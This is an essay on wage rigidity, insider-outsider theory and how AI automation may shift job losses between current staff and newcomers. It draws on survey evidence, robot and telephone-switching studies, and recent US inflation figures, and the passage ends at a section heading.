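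Law and collective bargaining also discourage pay cuts in Europe, where the share of firms that called them relevant ranged from 36% in Poland to 93% in Spain. But employers worry about morale even without a collective agreement. Du Caju and colleagues found that 83% of firms with no such agreement cited morale or effort as a reason not to cut pay, while only 33% cited law or collective bargaining.

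In a survey of laid-off workers in Illinois, reported by Microeconomic Insights, 45% of those who had lost union jobs said their contract prevented pay cuts. Across the whole survey, few workers blamed company pay scales, and minimum wages played only a very minor part. However, former employees may not know their employer's real reasons.

Wages can be sticky even without a lasting contract. The economist Supreet Kaur studied day labourers on farms in India. Their wages rose when good rains increased the demand for labour, but did not fall when the good conditions ended. Workers and employers in the villages Kaur surveyed thought wage cuts were unfair and made workers put in less effort.

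Another theory is that steady pay is a form of insurance. Workers dislike unpredictable incomes more than firms do, so they accept slightly lower average pay in return for pay that doesn't fall in bad years. European managers gave this reason less support than any other in the survey. Campbell and Kamlani found that it mattered for workers outside white-collar jobs, which makes it a less likely explanation for clerks and programmers.

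Hazell and Taska found in job advertisements that starting pay can be rigid too, and pay equity between colleagues explains why. Bewley argues that new recruits would probably not object to a lower wage if everyone in the same job earned it, but they resent earning less than colleagues who arrived earlier. On this account, starting pay is rigid only because the pay of current staff is rigid, whether or not current staff have bargaining power. Starting pay is more flexible in fast-food restaurants and supermarkets, where many people work part-time, turnover is high and staff seldom find out what others earn.

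An experiment described by Slate suggests that unequal treatment provokes people. Workers sold cards in pairs, and when the manager cut only one worker's pay without a real explanation, that worker sold 30% fewer cards.

The evidence is less clear on whether workers also compare their pay with what other firms offer. Keynes thought they did, and that cuts would therefore meet less resistance if every firm made them at once. But Bewley found in his interviews that morale depended almost entirely on comparisons within the firm (recounted in Econlib, 2013). Two-thirds of the European firms, however, said that comparisons with other employers mattered. Unions may explain some of the difference, since they tell workers what other firms pay.

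### When the value of a task falls for good

None of these studies examined pay cuts made because AI had taken over part of a job, so any claim about how well each explanation applies to such cuts is an inference.

A minimum wage would stay in place, because it doesn't depend on what a task is worth. But it would affect only low-paid work. A clerk on $50,000 earns about $24 an hour, well above the minimum in any US state. A collective agreement can prevent pay cuts until the parties renegotiate it, and perhaps for longer if the union is strong.

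The insurance explanation looks weaker if demand for clerks never returns, because a firm relies on good years to recover the cost of protecting its staff's pay in bad ones. It could keep protecting current staff for a while, but it would have little reason to offer new staff the same terms.

Employers should also worry less that a pay cut will drive away their best clerks if all employers need fewer clerks, because even a very good clerk would have fewer places to go. They could still worry about losing programmers or support agents whose skills are useful in other occupations. Concern for pay equity would keep employers from cutting starting pay only while enough people remain on the old scale, and an employer could make recruits' pay harder to compare with that scale by giving them a different job.

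Concern about morale seems likely to outlast most of these reasons, because the conditions that make workers accept a pay cut may be missing. An employer that adopts AI may be making more money than before. Howitt reports that almost all the managers Campbell and Kamlani surveyed thought a cut would reduce effort more if workers believed the firm was highly profitable. Clerks at a firm that profits from AI would see their pay fall while the owners gained. They might also doubt that a cut would save their jobs if they expect the software to take over more of their work the following year.

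Employers might eventually be able to justify a cut by pointing to lower pay at competing firms. Most of the managers in Blinder and Choi's survey thought workers were likely to accept a cut that brought pay into line with competitors. But some firm has to offer the lower wage first. A new accounting firm could do so most easily, because it has no staff on an older scale and could pay its clerks $44,000 from the start. If it then took customers from established firms, those firms could point to both a lower going rate and a real threat to jobs.

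## Would lower pay save the jobs that AI threatens?

Employers rarely cut pay, partly because they worry about morale, but that does not prove that anyone loses a job as a result. The economist Robert Barro raised this objection in 1977. If a job benefits both the worker and the employer but will end unless pay falls, they can agree on a lower wage then, even if they rarely changed it before.

A worker and an employer can agree on a wage only if the most the employer would pay is at least the worker's reservation wage, the lowest wage at which the worker would keep the job. Suppose a bookkeeping clerk earns $50,000 and would stay for $44,000, while the employer would pay up to $53,000. The wage can stay at $50,000 for years because it suits both. If the employer's maximum falls to $47,000, any wage between $44,000 and $47,000 is better for both than a layoff. If it falls to $40,000, the job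 ends because no wage suits both. Economists call this an efficient separation, although the worker may still fare badly afterwards.

Davis and Krolikowski (2023), in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, quote Barro's reason for expecting such agreements. If nothing prevents a deal, the employer and worker will decide whether to continue the job so as "to maximize the total pie possessed by the two parties". The wage then only determines how they divide it.

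If Barro is right, the earlier example of 1,000 clerks overstates the harm from fixed pay. A lower wage would have saved about 80 of their jobs, so those clerks and their employers would both have gained from a deal that kept them employed.

### What laid-off workers would have accepted

In the published version of the paper, Davis and Krolikowski (2025) report a direct test. They surveyed people in Illinois who began claiming unemployment benefit in autumn 2018, when inflation was low and jobs were plentiful. They asked those who had lost their jobs permanently whether they would have stayed for another 12 months at lower pay, and randomly varied the size of the cut. The table shows the results they give in Microeconomic Insights.

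| Size of pay cut | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker would have accepted it | 61% | 52% | 44% | 38% | 32% |
| It would also have saved the job, by workers' estimates | 23% | 16% | 18% | 13% | 12% |

Yet fewer than 3% of the job losers had discussed any cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer as an alternative to a layoff. Fewer than 1.5% had taken a wage cut in the year before they lost their job. In the 2023 version, Davis and Krolikowski count only seven workers out of 2,567 who raised the subject themselves.

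People who said they would take a hypothetical pay cut of 20% or 25% did go on to accept much lower pay, which suggests they meant what they said. Among those who found work during the study, the new job paid roughly 18% less on average than the old one.

Half of those who refused the proposed cut said they could find a better-paid job, and a fifth said they would rather not work than work at the lower wage. For these people, the layoff may well have been efficient. But 38% said the cut would feel like an insult, which suggests that some workers would give up a job worth keeping because they resent the cut.

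### Which layoffs were avoidable

The second row of the table is less certain than the first because it depends on what workers thought their employer would do. Davis and Krolikowski asked workers to guess why their employer had not discussed a pay cut. Of those who answered, 36% thought a cut would not have saved their job, and 16% said it would have hurt morale or driven away the best staff. Nearly 40% did not know.

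The estimate therefore depends on what we assume about the people who didn't know. For a 5% cut, the 2023 version counts 35% of permanent layoffs as avoidable if the cut would have worked for all of them, and 13% if it would have worked for none. The preferred estimate assumes that a cut would have worked as often for them as for the people who gave a reason. In the published results, the range is 12% to 35%.

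The study's main weakness is that it did not survey employers. Laid-off workers may not know why their jobs were cut, for example that the firm had lost its biggest customer. Davis and Krolikowski compare their results with Bertheau and colleagues' survey of nearly 2,500 Danish firms, which covered the pandemic year of 2020. Of the firms that had laid people off, 59% said pay cuts would not have saved the jobs. When asked how large a cut in total salary costs could have prevented the layoffs, 18% named a figure of 20% or less, and 61% did not know. The 18% is a share of firms, not layoffs, and comes from a severe downturn, but it gives no reason to think the Illinois workers were wildly optimistic.

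The survey also missed successful deals, because workers who kept their jobs by taking a pay cut did not claim benefits. But if employers often proposed cuts, some proposals would have failed, and those workers would have appeared in the survey. Only 9.1% of the people invited took part, so respondents may not be typical.

A deal with one worker can also affect the others. Davis and Krolikowski describe a study by Krueger and Mas of a Firestone tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, where defects rose around the time the company announced it would demand concessions on pay, benefits and working hours. A few angry employees could do enough damage to outweigh the savings from everyone who would have accepted a cut. Some layoffs that look avoidable when only one worker is considered may therefore be cheaper for the firm overall.

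### Evidence from an Austrian benefit reform

*Marginal Jobs and Job Surplus* (Jäger, Schoefer and Zweimüller, 2022) tested Barro's view using a policy change rather than people's opinions. In 1988, Austria raised the maximum duration of unemployment benefit in certain regions from 30 to 209 weeks for workers aged 50 and over with long work histories. This made leaving a job more attractive. Over the next five years, 51.7% of the jobs held by eligible workers ended, compared with an expected 40.8% without the reform.

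On Barro's view, the extra jobs that ended were the ones with the smallest total benefit to worker and employer, because an employer that valued a worker highly enough could have raised their pay to keep them. The surviving jobs should therefore have been unusually secure. But the researchers found that after Austria abolished the programme in 1993, these jobs ended at the same rate as those of similar workers who had never been eligible.

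Rigid pay can explain this. If an employer can't pay a 51-year-old more than a 49-year-old doing the same work, it loses eligible workers who gain little from staying, even if they are valuable to the firm. Workers who gain a lot from their jobs stay, including some whom the employer barely wants to keep and may cut when demand next falls. The effect was concentrated in firms where pay seemed likely to be rigid, such as those that gave everyone similar rises.

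The result applies to older workers with long service, and the first problem in Austria was that employers did not raise pay. The result is therefore stronger evidence against Barro's assumption that employers and workers will find a deal than it is evidence about pay cuts.

### Do employers with rigid pay lay off more people?

If employers and workers usually fail to agree on pay cuts, employers with more rigid pay should lay off more people. *Wage Rigidity and Employment Outcomes* (Ehrlich and Montes, 2024) estimates that rigidity prevented 27.1% of the pay cuts that the workplaces studied would otherwise have made. It predicts that this average level of rigidity raises a workplace's layoff rate by 3.3 percentage points, lowers its quit rate by 7.4 points and lowers its hiring rate by 2.0 points.

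People are less likely to quit when their pay is protected, so an employer who needs a smaller workforce can rely less on attrition. Some of the extra layoffs may therefore replace resignations. Layoffs and quits together are 4.1 points lower in these estimates, so a higher layoff rate does not by itself mean that a workplace loses jobs faster.

The estimates also depend heavily on the method. The *Online Appendix to Wage Rigidity and Employment Outcomes*, which covers German workplaces from 1997 to 2003, shows almost no link between rigid pay and layoffs in simple comparisons. That could be because secure firms avoid pay cuts and seldom need layoffs, which would hide any harm from rigidity. To get round this, Ehrlich and Montes used differences in rigidity that came from wage agreements covering a whole industry in a German state, and found a link. One estimate implies that average rigidity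 adds 4.2 points to the layoff rate, but the margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 8 points. The estimate could also be off if wage agreements affect layoffs other than through rigid pay.

Evidence from Brazil also links rigid pay to layoffs, but suggests a smaller effect. Brazil's constitution forbids employers to cut contracted wages unless a collective agreement allows it, though bonuses and overtime can fall. *Separations Revisited* (Dobbin, Fernandez and Zohar, 2026) therefore measures how rigid a manufacturing firm's pay is by the share that comes from contracted wages. That share is 83% in a fairly flexible firm and 98% in a fairly rigid one. In a simple comparison, the more rigid firm's layoff rate is 2.9 percentage points higher. Once the paper adjusts for productivity and the kinds of workers each firm employs, the gap shrinks to 0.7 points, compared with an average layoff rate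 of nearly 17% a year.

Dobbin and colleagues also found that the most productive 5% of firms laid off 8.8% of their workers a year, compared with 22.3% at the least productive 5%. They attribute part of the difference to the gap between what workers produce and what they earn. If an employer pays a worker $60,000, the worker's output can fall by $20,000 before the employer loses money on the job if the worker brings in $80,000, but by only $2,000 if the worker brings in $62,000.

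Two studies of the United States also connect rigidity with job losses. Kurmann and McEntarfer (2017), in *Downward Wage Rigidity in the United States*, found that firms with signs of rigid pay lost more jobs and hired less in the Great Recession. Murray (2019) used the fact that firms change pay at different times of year, so the crash of autumn 2008 left some more exposed to rigidity than others. The results suggest that this exposure caused firms to cut jobs. Rigidity seems to cause some layoffs, but in Illinois and Brazil most would probably have happened anyway.

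### When AI can do the work

AI changes the calculation by giving the employer another way to get the work done. An employer will keep a worker only if their pay is no higher than this amount:

maximum pay = cost of doing the work with AI + value the worker adds beyond AI

The cost of AI includes buying the software, setting it up, checking its output and correcting its mistakes. A worker might add value beyond what the AI can do by handling unusual cases or knowing the customers. Suppose a worker earns $60,000, would stay for $48,000 and adds $12,000 of such value.

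| Yearly cost of doing the work with AI | Most the employer would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | $67,000 | The job survives at current pay |
| $40,000 | $52,000 | A 13% pay cut saves the job |
| $3,000 | $15,000 | No acceptable pay cut saves the job |

Wage rigidity destroys this job only when AI costs between $36,000 and $48,000, which means the most the employer would pay the worker is between $48,000 and $60,000. If AI costs more, the job survives without a pay cut, and if it costs less, the worker would not accept a cut deep enough to save the job.

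The faster AI gets cheaper, the less time the job spends in the band. If the full cost of doing the work with AI falls by 10% a year, it drops from $48,000 to $36,000 in about two years and nine months. If the cost halves every year, the same drop takes five months. A pay cut agreed when AI costs $40,000 would save the job for a year in the first case and for less than two months in the second.

A pay cut that saves a job only briefly may not be worthwhile for the employer. Ehrlich and Montes estimate that cutting a worker's pay costs the employer as much as 33% of an average worker's annual compensation, which would be about $20,000 if the estimate applied here. Keeping the worker at $48,000 when the employer would pay up to $52,000 saves only $4,000 a year, so the employer would need five years to recover the cost, even if AI got no cheaper. The estimate comes from a model of German workplaces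 before AI and may not carry over. But it suggests that an employer could reasonably choose a layoff even when the worker would accept a large enough cut.

Workers may also accept less if other employers adopt AI too, because they may have no better offer. The worker in this example might then stay for $40,000, and the job could survive until AI costs $28,000. With AI costs halving every year, this would extend the time in the band from five months to about nine.

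### How cheap is AI compared with workers?

Figures on AI costs differ enormously, partly because they cover different work. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Fortune, 2026). But Nvidia's researchers use huge amounts of computing to build AI, so their costs are of little use in estimating what it costs to automate bookkeeping. Fortune also cites a 2024 MIT study in which automation made economic sense in only 23% of jobs that depend mainly on vision. That study covered visual work at earlier prices, so it is a poor guide to what AI agents can do with text and code now.

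Figures for office tasks are much lower. eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* reports a comparison in which AI agents cost 90–96% less than humans and finished 88% faster, but succeeded less often. Intentional Insights' *AI Is 25 Times Cheaper* describes research by Ryan Stevens using payments data from thousands of firms. Among the firms most exposed to AI, each $1 fall in spending on online freelancers was accompanied by about $0.03 of extra spending on AI. The article calls this a 20- to 25-fold saving, although $0.03 per dollar would imply about 33-fold. Either figure may overstate the saving, because the firms' own staff may have taken over some of the freelancers' work or spent time supervising the AI.

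If AI could do the $60,000 worker's tasks for 90–96% less, it would cost $2,400 to $6,000 a year, excluding the cost of checking and correcting its work. Even at $6,000, a worker who would accept no less than $48,000 would have to add at least $42,000 of value beyond the AI to keep the job. A pay cut would save the job only if that added value were between $42,000 and $54,000, since above that range the employer could keep the worker at full pay. Further falls in the price of AI would matter little, because they could reduce the highest wage the employer would pay by no more than $6,000. Improvements in what AI can do could move the job through this range much faster, by reducing the value the worker adds.

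The need to check and correct AI's work slows this down. If an accounting firm still needs someone to review every set of books, using AI costs the firm much more than the price of the software. Jobs may stay in the band longest where AI makes mistakes that are expensive to find. But a resentful worker could also do a lot of damage in these jobs, so employers may be especially reluctant to cut pay.

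Even where a pay cut would save a job, the worker has to believe the employer's account of what AI can do before agreeing to it. An employer who wants to cut pay has a reason to exaggerate the threat, and the worker can't easily check the claim. Economists have long argued that such private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Davis and Krolikowski doubt that it explains their results, because people should still try to negotiate when information is private, and almost nobody they studied in Illinois did.

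Employers sometimes pay people to leave instead. Fortune reported that Microsoft had offered thousands of employees a voluntary buyout, the largest in the company's history. The worker in the example earns $12,000 a year more than the least they would accept to stay, so a buyout has to replace that amount for as long as they expect the job to last. If they expect AI to take over the work within a year, about $12,000 might be enough.

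## Why might newcomers bear the loss instead of current staff?

An employer that wants fewer staff may pay some of them to leave, as Microsoft offered to do, but nobody compensates the people it would otherwise have hired. Insider-outsider theory is one attempt to explain this difference. Insiders are staff who would be costly to replace, and outsiders lack that protection. Employers are reluctant to cut pay because they fear damaging morale, but according to the theory, insiders can also insist on keeping their current pay.

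### How high insiders can hold their pay

In *Insiders versus Outsiders* (2000), Lindbeck and Snower survey the theory they began developing in the 1980s. Replacing a worker has some unavoidable costs, such as recruitment and training. Insiders add other costs to protect themselves, for example by winning severance pay, notice periods and seniority rules. Even without a union, they can also refuse to help a newcomer who has undercut their pay, or make that person's working life unpleasant.

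These costs set an upper limit on an insider's pay:

w ≤ r + c

Here w is the insider's yearly pay, r is the pay an equally productive outsider would accept, and c is the cost of replacing the insider, spread over the years the replacement is likely to stay.

Suppose unemployed bookkeeping clerks would work for $44,000. Dismissing a current clerk costs the employer $6,000, and recruiting and training a new one costs $12,000. If the new clerk stays for three years, the total of $18,000 comes to $6,000 a year, ignoring interest. Current clerks can therefore hold their pay at $50,000, because the employer would gain by replacing them only if they were paid more than that.

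Some economists doubt that staff would carry out a threat to shun or harass newcomers, because doing so would also make their own work harder. Lindbeck and Snower reply that staff may put up with this now to discourage undercutting later. This kind of protection works against people who would work for lower pay, but not against AI, because hostility has no effect on software.

### Keeping a clerk but not hiring one

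The same costs make an employer treat current and future staff differently when demand falls. Let v be the most that the employer would pay per year to have a clerk do the work. Let f be the yearly share of the dismissal cost ($2,000) and h the yearly share of the recruitment and training cost ($4,000). Then:

- the employer keeps a current clerk if v ≥ w − f
- the employer hires a new clerk at the same pay if v ≥ w + h

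If pay is $50,000, an employer keeps a current clerk unless v falls below $48,000, but hires a new one only if v is at least $54,000. If AI lowers v to $51,000, the employer keeps its current clerks but doesn't replace those who leave, so the whole loss falls on people who would have applied.

An employer that expects AI to improve has another reason not to hire, because it might soon have to pay to dismiss the new worker. In *Technological Change and Unions*, Huetsch (2024) models firms that adopt automation gradually and shrink their workforce in advance to avoid such dismissal costs. Hiring can therefore fall before the technology can do the work.

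### Why starting pay doesn't fall enough

Lower starting pay could restore hiring. Suppose a new clerk becomes an insider after one year and then earns $50,000 a year. If v is $51,000 and recruitment and training cost $4,000 a year, the employer can pay up to $141,000 over three years, which leaves $41,000 for the first year. An outsider who would accept $44,000 a year, or $132,000 in total, should be willing to start at $32,000. Any starting salary between $32,000 and $41,000 would be better for both of them than leaving the job unfilled.

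High pay for insiders reduces hiring only when employers and newcomers fail to strike such deals, and Lindbeck and Snower give several reasons why this happens. Newcomers may be unable to live on such low starting pay, and a minimum wage or a union may rule it out. Newcomers may also suspect that the employer will dismiss them before they reach full pay and replace them with another low-paid beginner. And once the employer has paid to recruit and train them, they can demand higher pay.

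Current staff have their own reasons to object to lower pay for newcomers. If newcomers are paid less, the employer has a reason to hire more of them, and they later compete with current staff for the same jobs. The employer might then be tempted to keep the juniors and dismiss the more expensive seniors.

Unions often resist two-tier pay, in which new hires go on a lower scale than existing staff. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, point out that existing staff could in principle use the savings to raise their own pay, but suggest that unions hold back partly because workers on the lower scale might eventually take control of wage-setting.

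Temporary and outsourced contracts avoid this problem by preventing newcomers from becoming insiders. If a clerk's pay stays at $44,000 and recruitment and training cost $4,000 a year, the employer spends $48,000 a year, so the clerk is worth hiring when v is $51,000. Permanent staff may also benefit, because the employer can dismiss temporary workers first. Lindbeck and Snower cite research by Dolado and Bentolila in which a rise in the number of fixed-term workers increased the pay of permanent ones.

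For many employers, leaving the vacancy unfilled is still the easiest choice, because it needs nobody's agreement and the person who would have been hired isn't there to object. Under a two-tier pay scale, recruits resent earning less than colleagues in the same office, and employers seldom lower the advertised wage for an existing job. Outsourcing makes the difference in pay less obvious, but the employer has to separate the outsourced work from what permanent staff do.

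### Why the lost openings may not return

Blanchard and Summers wanted to explain why European unemployment had risen so far and stayed high. It rose from an average of 1.9% in the 1960s to 12% in 1985 in Britain, and from 0.8% to 8.4% in West Germany. They thought shocks such as higher oil prices could explain the rise but not why it lasted.

In their model, current employees set pay with only their own jobs in mind, and employers then decide how many people to employ. If those who lose their jobs also lose their say over pay, employment follows a simple rule, leaving out a constant:

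employment this year = employment last year + unexpected change in demand

Suppose demand drops without warning and 100 of 1,000 clerks lose their jobs. The following year, the remaining 900 choose a wage at which employers want 900 clerks. If demand then recovers as expected, they take the benefit as higher pay and the 100 jobs don't come back. If the dismissed clerks still had a say in the wage, the group would choose a lower one and employment would recover. If dismissed clerks lose their say only after some time, a short downturn does little lasting harm, but a long one can reduce employment permanently.

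In this model, workers lose their jobs only when demand falls unexpectedly. Clerks who see the fall coming accept lower pay in advance and stay employed, so AI would destroy jobs if it spread suddenly but only lower wages if it spread slowly and predictably. But this assumes that staff accept cuts in base pay, which are rare in practice, so even a predictable decline could lead to job losses.

Lindbeck and Snower reject this version of the theory. Taken literally, it implies that unemployment would eventually reach zero or 100%, and they found little empirical support for it. They put more weight on how unemployment affects outsiders, whose skills fade and who may look for work less actively. Employers also begin to distrust people who have been out of work for a long time. These effects could also hurt young people who never got a first job in an AI-exposed occupation, although they may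 still be free to choose a different occupation.

### Robots in German factories

Industrial robots offer a test of whether newcomers bear the loss. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 local labour markets in Germany from 1994 to 2014. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries installed nationally. They used robot installations in other rich countries to separate the effect of the technology from events particular to Germany.

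Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.47%. The table divides that change among groups of workers, first for all areas and then separately for areas with strong unions and areas with weak ones.

| Contribution to the change in manufacturing employment | All areas | Strong unions | Weak unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers of 1994 still at the same plant | +0.17% | +0.26% | +0.13% |
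| Factory workers of 1994 at another factory | −0.25% | −0.26% | −0.29% |
| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.25% | −0.13% | −0.42% |
| Others who moved into manufacturing | −0.14% | −0.12% | −0.17% |
| Total | −0.47% | −0.26% | −0.75% |

Robots made existing staff more likely to stay at their plant. Many of them moved to different work there, usually better paid and less routine. Workers who had to leave often earned less and did not easily recover. But more than 80% of the fall in manufacturing jobs came from fewer people entering the sector, especially young people starting their careers.

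Those young people mostly found other work. Growth in services offset the losses in manufacturing, so total employment hardly changed, and more young people in exposed areas went to university. Dauth and colleagues think the young may even have gained in the long run. The estimates for young people are imprecise, and with the more cautious of the paper's two methods for calculating margins of error, the effect on their factory jobs could be zero.

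The comparison by union strength supports only half of the theory. Current staff were more likely to stay where unions were strong, as the theory predicts. But young people also lost fewer factory jobs there, while a simple reading of the theory predicts they would lose more. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, so unions may not be the cause. German works councils, which represent staff inside a firm, can agree to depart from industry-wide pay deals to prevent mass layoffs, and that flexibility may have helped newcomers too.

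American evidence fits the theory better. Huetsch compared US metropolitan areas where many routine manual workers belonged to unions with areas where few did. Between 1980 and 1990, the routine manual employment share of workers under 30 fell by an extra 11% in the highly unionised areas. Their pay fell by an extra 9% relative to the average for such work. Total routine manual employment also fell faster there at first, but by 2020 it had fallen almost as far in the less unionised areas. Although this evidence is also correlational, unions seem to have changed who lost out and when, with little effect on how many jobs eventually disappeared.

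### Telephone operators

The mechanisation of US telephone exchanges had nearly the opposite effect. In 1920, operators connected most calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced operators with mechanical switches in exchanges that served more than half of the network. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the effects by using differences in when cities switched. They focused on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

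To see what happened to existing operators, they followed individual women from one census to the next, comparing operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among operators who still worked, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points.

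Young women who entered the labour market afterwards did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city switched, which removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross's best estimate of the change in this group's employment rate is almost exactly zero, though they can't firmly exclude a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. More of these women became typists, secretaries and waitresses. The typical pay of their occupations fell by about 1%, and by about 2% for those aged 16 to 20.

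Replacement costs probably protected factory workers better than they protected telephone operators, because factories still needed their workers. A German plant with new robots had other tasks for experienced staff. In most of the smaller American cities, an exchange switched all its customers at once and had little use for its operators the next day. The operators also had little bargaining power, since company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s.

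On this reading, partial automation mainly reduces openings for newcomers, while near-complete automation puts current staff out of work. AI that does a tenth of the clerks' work would have effects like those of the robots, and young workers in exposed US occupations have so far lost ground in a way that fits that pattern. But if AI could do almost all of the work, the employer would have little reason to keep anyone, however expensive it would be to replace them with another person.

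### Europe, the United States and union agreements

Most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason (employment at will). In the clerks' example, removing the $6,000 dismissal cost lowers the limit on insider pay from $50,000 to $48,000. The employer would also dismiss a clerk on $50,000 as soon as v fell below that amount. American newcomers are still at a disadvantage, though a smaller one, because recruitment and training cost money. AI should therefore lead to more layoffs in the United States and longer hiring freezes in much of Europe.

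Lindbeck and Snower report patterns that fit this expectation. In countries where insiders have secure jobs, unemployment varies more among groups such as the young than among core workers. Over the business cycle, the number of people employed changes less relative to output in Western Europe than in the United States. They acknowledge that other theories can explain some of this evidence.

Sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement sets pay across an industry, also protects insiders. If the agreement covers new firms, they can't undercut established ones by paying clerks less from the start.

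Unions can also bargain over the technology. The Writers Guild of America, the US screenwriters' union, won a contract in 2023 that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-generated text as source material. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which protects some openings as well as current jobs. An agreement that only prevented AI-related dismissals would leave an employer free to stop hiring.

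### What a bad start costs

Young people who start work in a weak labour market earn less for years. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that male college graduates in Canada earned about 9% less at first if they graduated in a typical recession. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten. If the gap shrank steadily, the total loss was a little under half a year's pay.

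A recession reduces openings in most occupations, but AI may reduce them in only some, which would give newcomers more chance to find work elsewhere. Huetsch's model of the US economy after 1980 includes this option. In the model, workers already in routine jobs would have given up to 10% of their lifetime consumption to avoid automation, compared with up to 7% for those who entered such jobs later. The newcomers lost less because only people particularly suited to routine work still chose it. Strong unions reduced existing workers' losses by up to 4% of consumption and increased newcomers' losses by up to 2%.

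Even if most of the lost jobs are ones newcomers would have taken, newcomers may not suffer most of the total harm. An 18-year-old who can no longer become a clerk may lose little by training for something else, but someone who has just finished an accounting course has already spent time and money on skills that employers no longer want from beginners.

### Does AI make insiders easier to replace?

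Insiders owe part of their bargaining power to what they know. Blanchard and Summers argue that even without a union, an employer can't credibly threaten to replace its whole workforce, because new workers would lack the necessary expertise. AI could weaken this protection by shortening training, for example if a system can search years of correspondence and show a new clerk how the firm handles each client.

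Suppose this cuts the cost of recruiting and training a clerk from $12,000 to $3,000. Replacing a current clerk then costs $3,000 a year instead of $6,000, and the limit on insider pay falls from $50,000 to $47,000. A new clerk on $50,000 now costs the employer $51,000 a year, which is just worth paying when v is $51,000, so in this case AI helps outsiders at the expense of insiders.

But much of what experienced staff know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing the work and can't easily write it down. An experienced clerk may notice that an invoice looks wrong for a particular client without being able to state a rule. If AI takes over the routine entries and leaves such cases to people, the remaining job is harder to learn, and beginners lose the simple work they used to learn from. If recruitment and training then cost $24,000, the limit on insider pay rises to $54,000, and a new clerk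 on $50,000 costs the employer $58,000 a year.

These explanations extend theories that economists developed long before modern AI, and the answer may differ between occupations. Support agents who answer similar questions all day probably leave better records of what they know than auditors do. Staff can also influence the outcome, since those who fear replacement have a reason not to write down what they know. An employer who stops training beginners will have fewer experienced staff in ten years, which would make the remaining ones more expensive to replace.

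## How far can labour costs fall without a pay cut or a layoff?

An employer can lower its labour costs without cutting nominal pay or dismissing anyone. It can freeze pay while prices rise, leave jobs empty when people resign, and spend less on what staff get besides base pay. Insiders who are costly to replace can often keep their salaries from falling, but they can't stop prices from rising or colleagues from resigning. These measures take time, so whether they are enough depends largely on how quickly AI reduces demand for the work.

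### Freezing pay while prices rise

If prices rise by 3% a year, a frozen salary loses about 2.9% of its purchasing power each year. The time a freeze needs to produce a given fall in real pay is:

years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − fall)) ÷ ln(1 + inflation)

A 15% fall takes 16 years at 1% inflation, about five and a half years at 3%, and a little over three years at 5%.

James Tobin used this mechanism to argue for mild inflation in a 1972 address to the American Economic Association. At any time, some labour markets have too few workers and others too many. Pay rises where workers are scarce but doesn't fall where they are plentiful, so the surplus lasts. Extra spending across the economy raises wages and prices in the markets short of workers and creates jobs in the others. Paul Krugman, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, recalls that fellow graduate students saw the address as a last stand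 against Milton Friedman's view that inflation can't keep unemployment down in the long run. Krugman now thinks Tobin was right about periods of low inflation.

Akerlof, Perry and Dickens (1996), in *Low Inflation or No Inflation*, simulated an economy of thousands of firms, each facing random changes in demand and supply, at different rates of inflation. With moderate inflation, a struggling firm could lower its relative pay by giving smaller rises than other firms. Without inflation, it had to cut money wages or employ fewer people. Lowering inflation from 3% to zero raised unemployment by 1 to 3 percentage points, and the increase was permanent because at any time some firms need lower real wages.

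They cite evidence from 1962, when inflation was about 1%, that firms freeze pay rather than cut it. In non-union manufacturing that year, 47% of production workers got no general rise, but fewer than one in a thousand worked for a firm that made a general cut.

The unemployment estimate is less certain. When Akerlof and colleagues fitted a simpler version of the model to postwar data, it predicted inflation only marginally better than the standard model. They note that inflation was mostly too high in those years for rigidity to matter much. The simpler model did far better on the 1930s, when prices stopped falling even though unemployment stayed high. Supporters of zero inflation replied that US inflation had fallen in the early 1990s without hurting growth. But it had fallen only to a little under 3%, a rate at which the model predicts little harm.

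### How much room US inflation gives employers now

US consumer prices rose by 3.7% over the year to September 2026. This is the latest annual rate because the 2025 government shutdown left no figure for October 2025 to compare with, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*. At 3.7% inflation, a pay freeze lowers real pay by 15% in about four and a half years. Prices rose by 22.0% over the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, so anyone whose pay stayed the same lost about 18% in real terms.

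Few employers have gone that far. In the Atlanta Fed's *3-Month Moving Average of Unweighted Unchanged Hourly Wage Growth* (2026), 13.1% of workers had the same hourly pay in January 2026 as a year earlier. This figure comes from survey answers, while the earlier figure of one-third comes from older ADP payroll records, so the difference doesn't show that freezes have become rare.

Most workers get a rise, but on average it no longer keeps up with prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) reports that private-sector wages and salaries grew 3.1% over the year to September, a fall of 0.6% after inflation. The real fall in the year to June was 0.3%, according to Reuters' *Slower wage growth curbs US labor costs in third quarter* (2026). The index holds the mix of jobs fixed, so a change in that mix did not cause these declines. The declines are also small, and even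 at 0.6% a year, real pay would take 27 years to fall by 15%.

None of this shows that AI has lowered pay. The figures cover every kind of work, and Reuters attributes the rise in prices mostly to the war with Iran and partly to the boom in AI investment.

### Where inflation helps less

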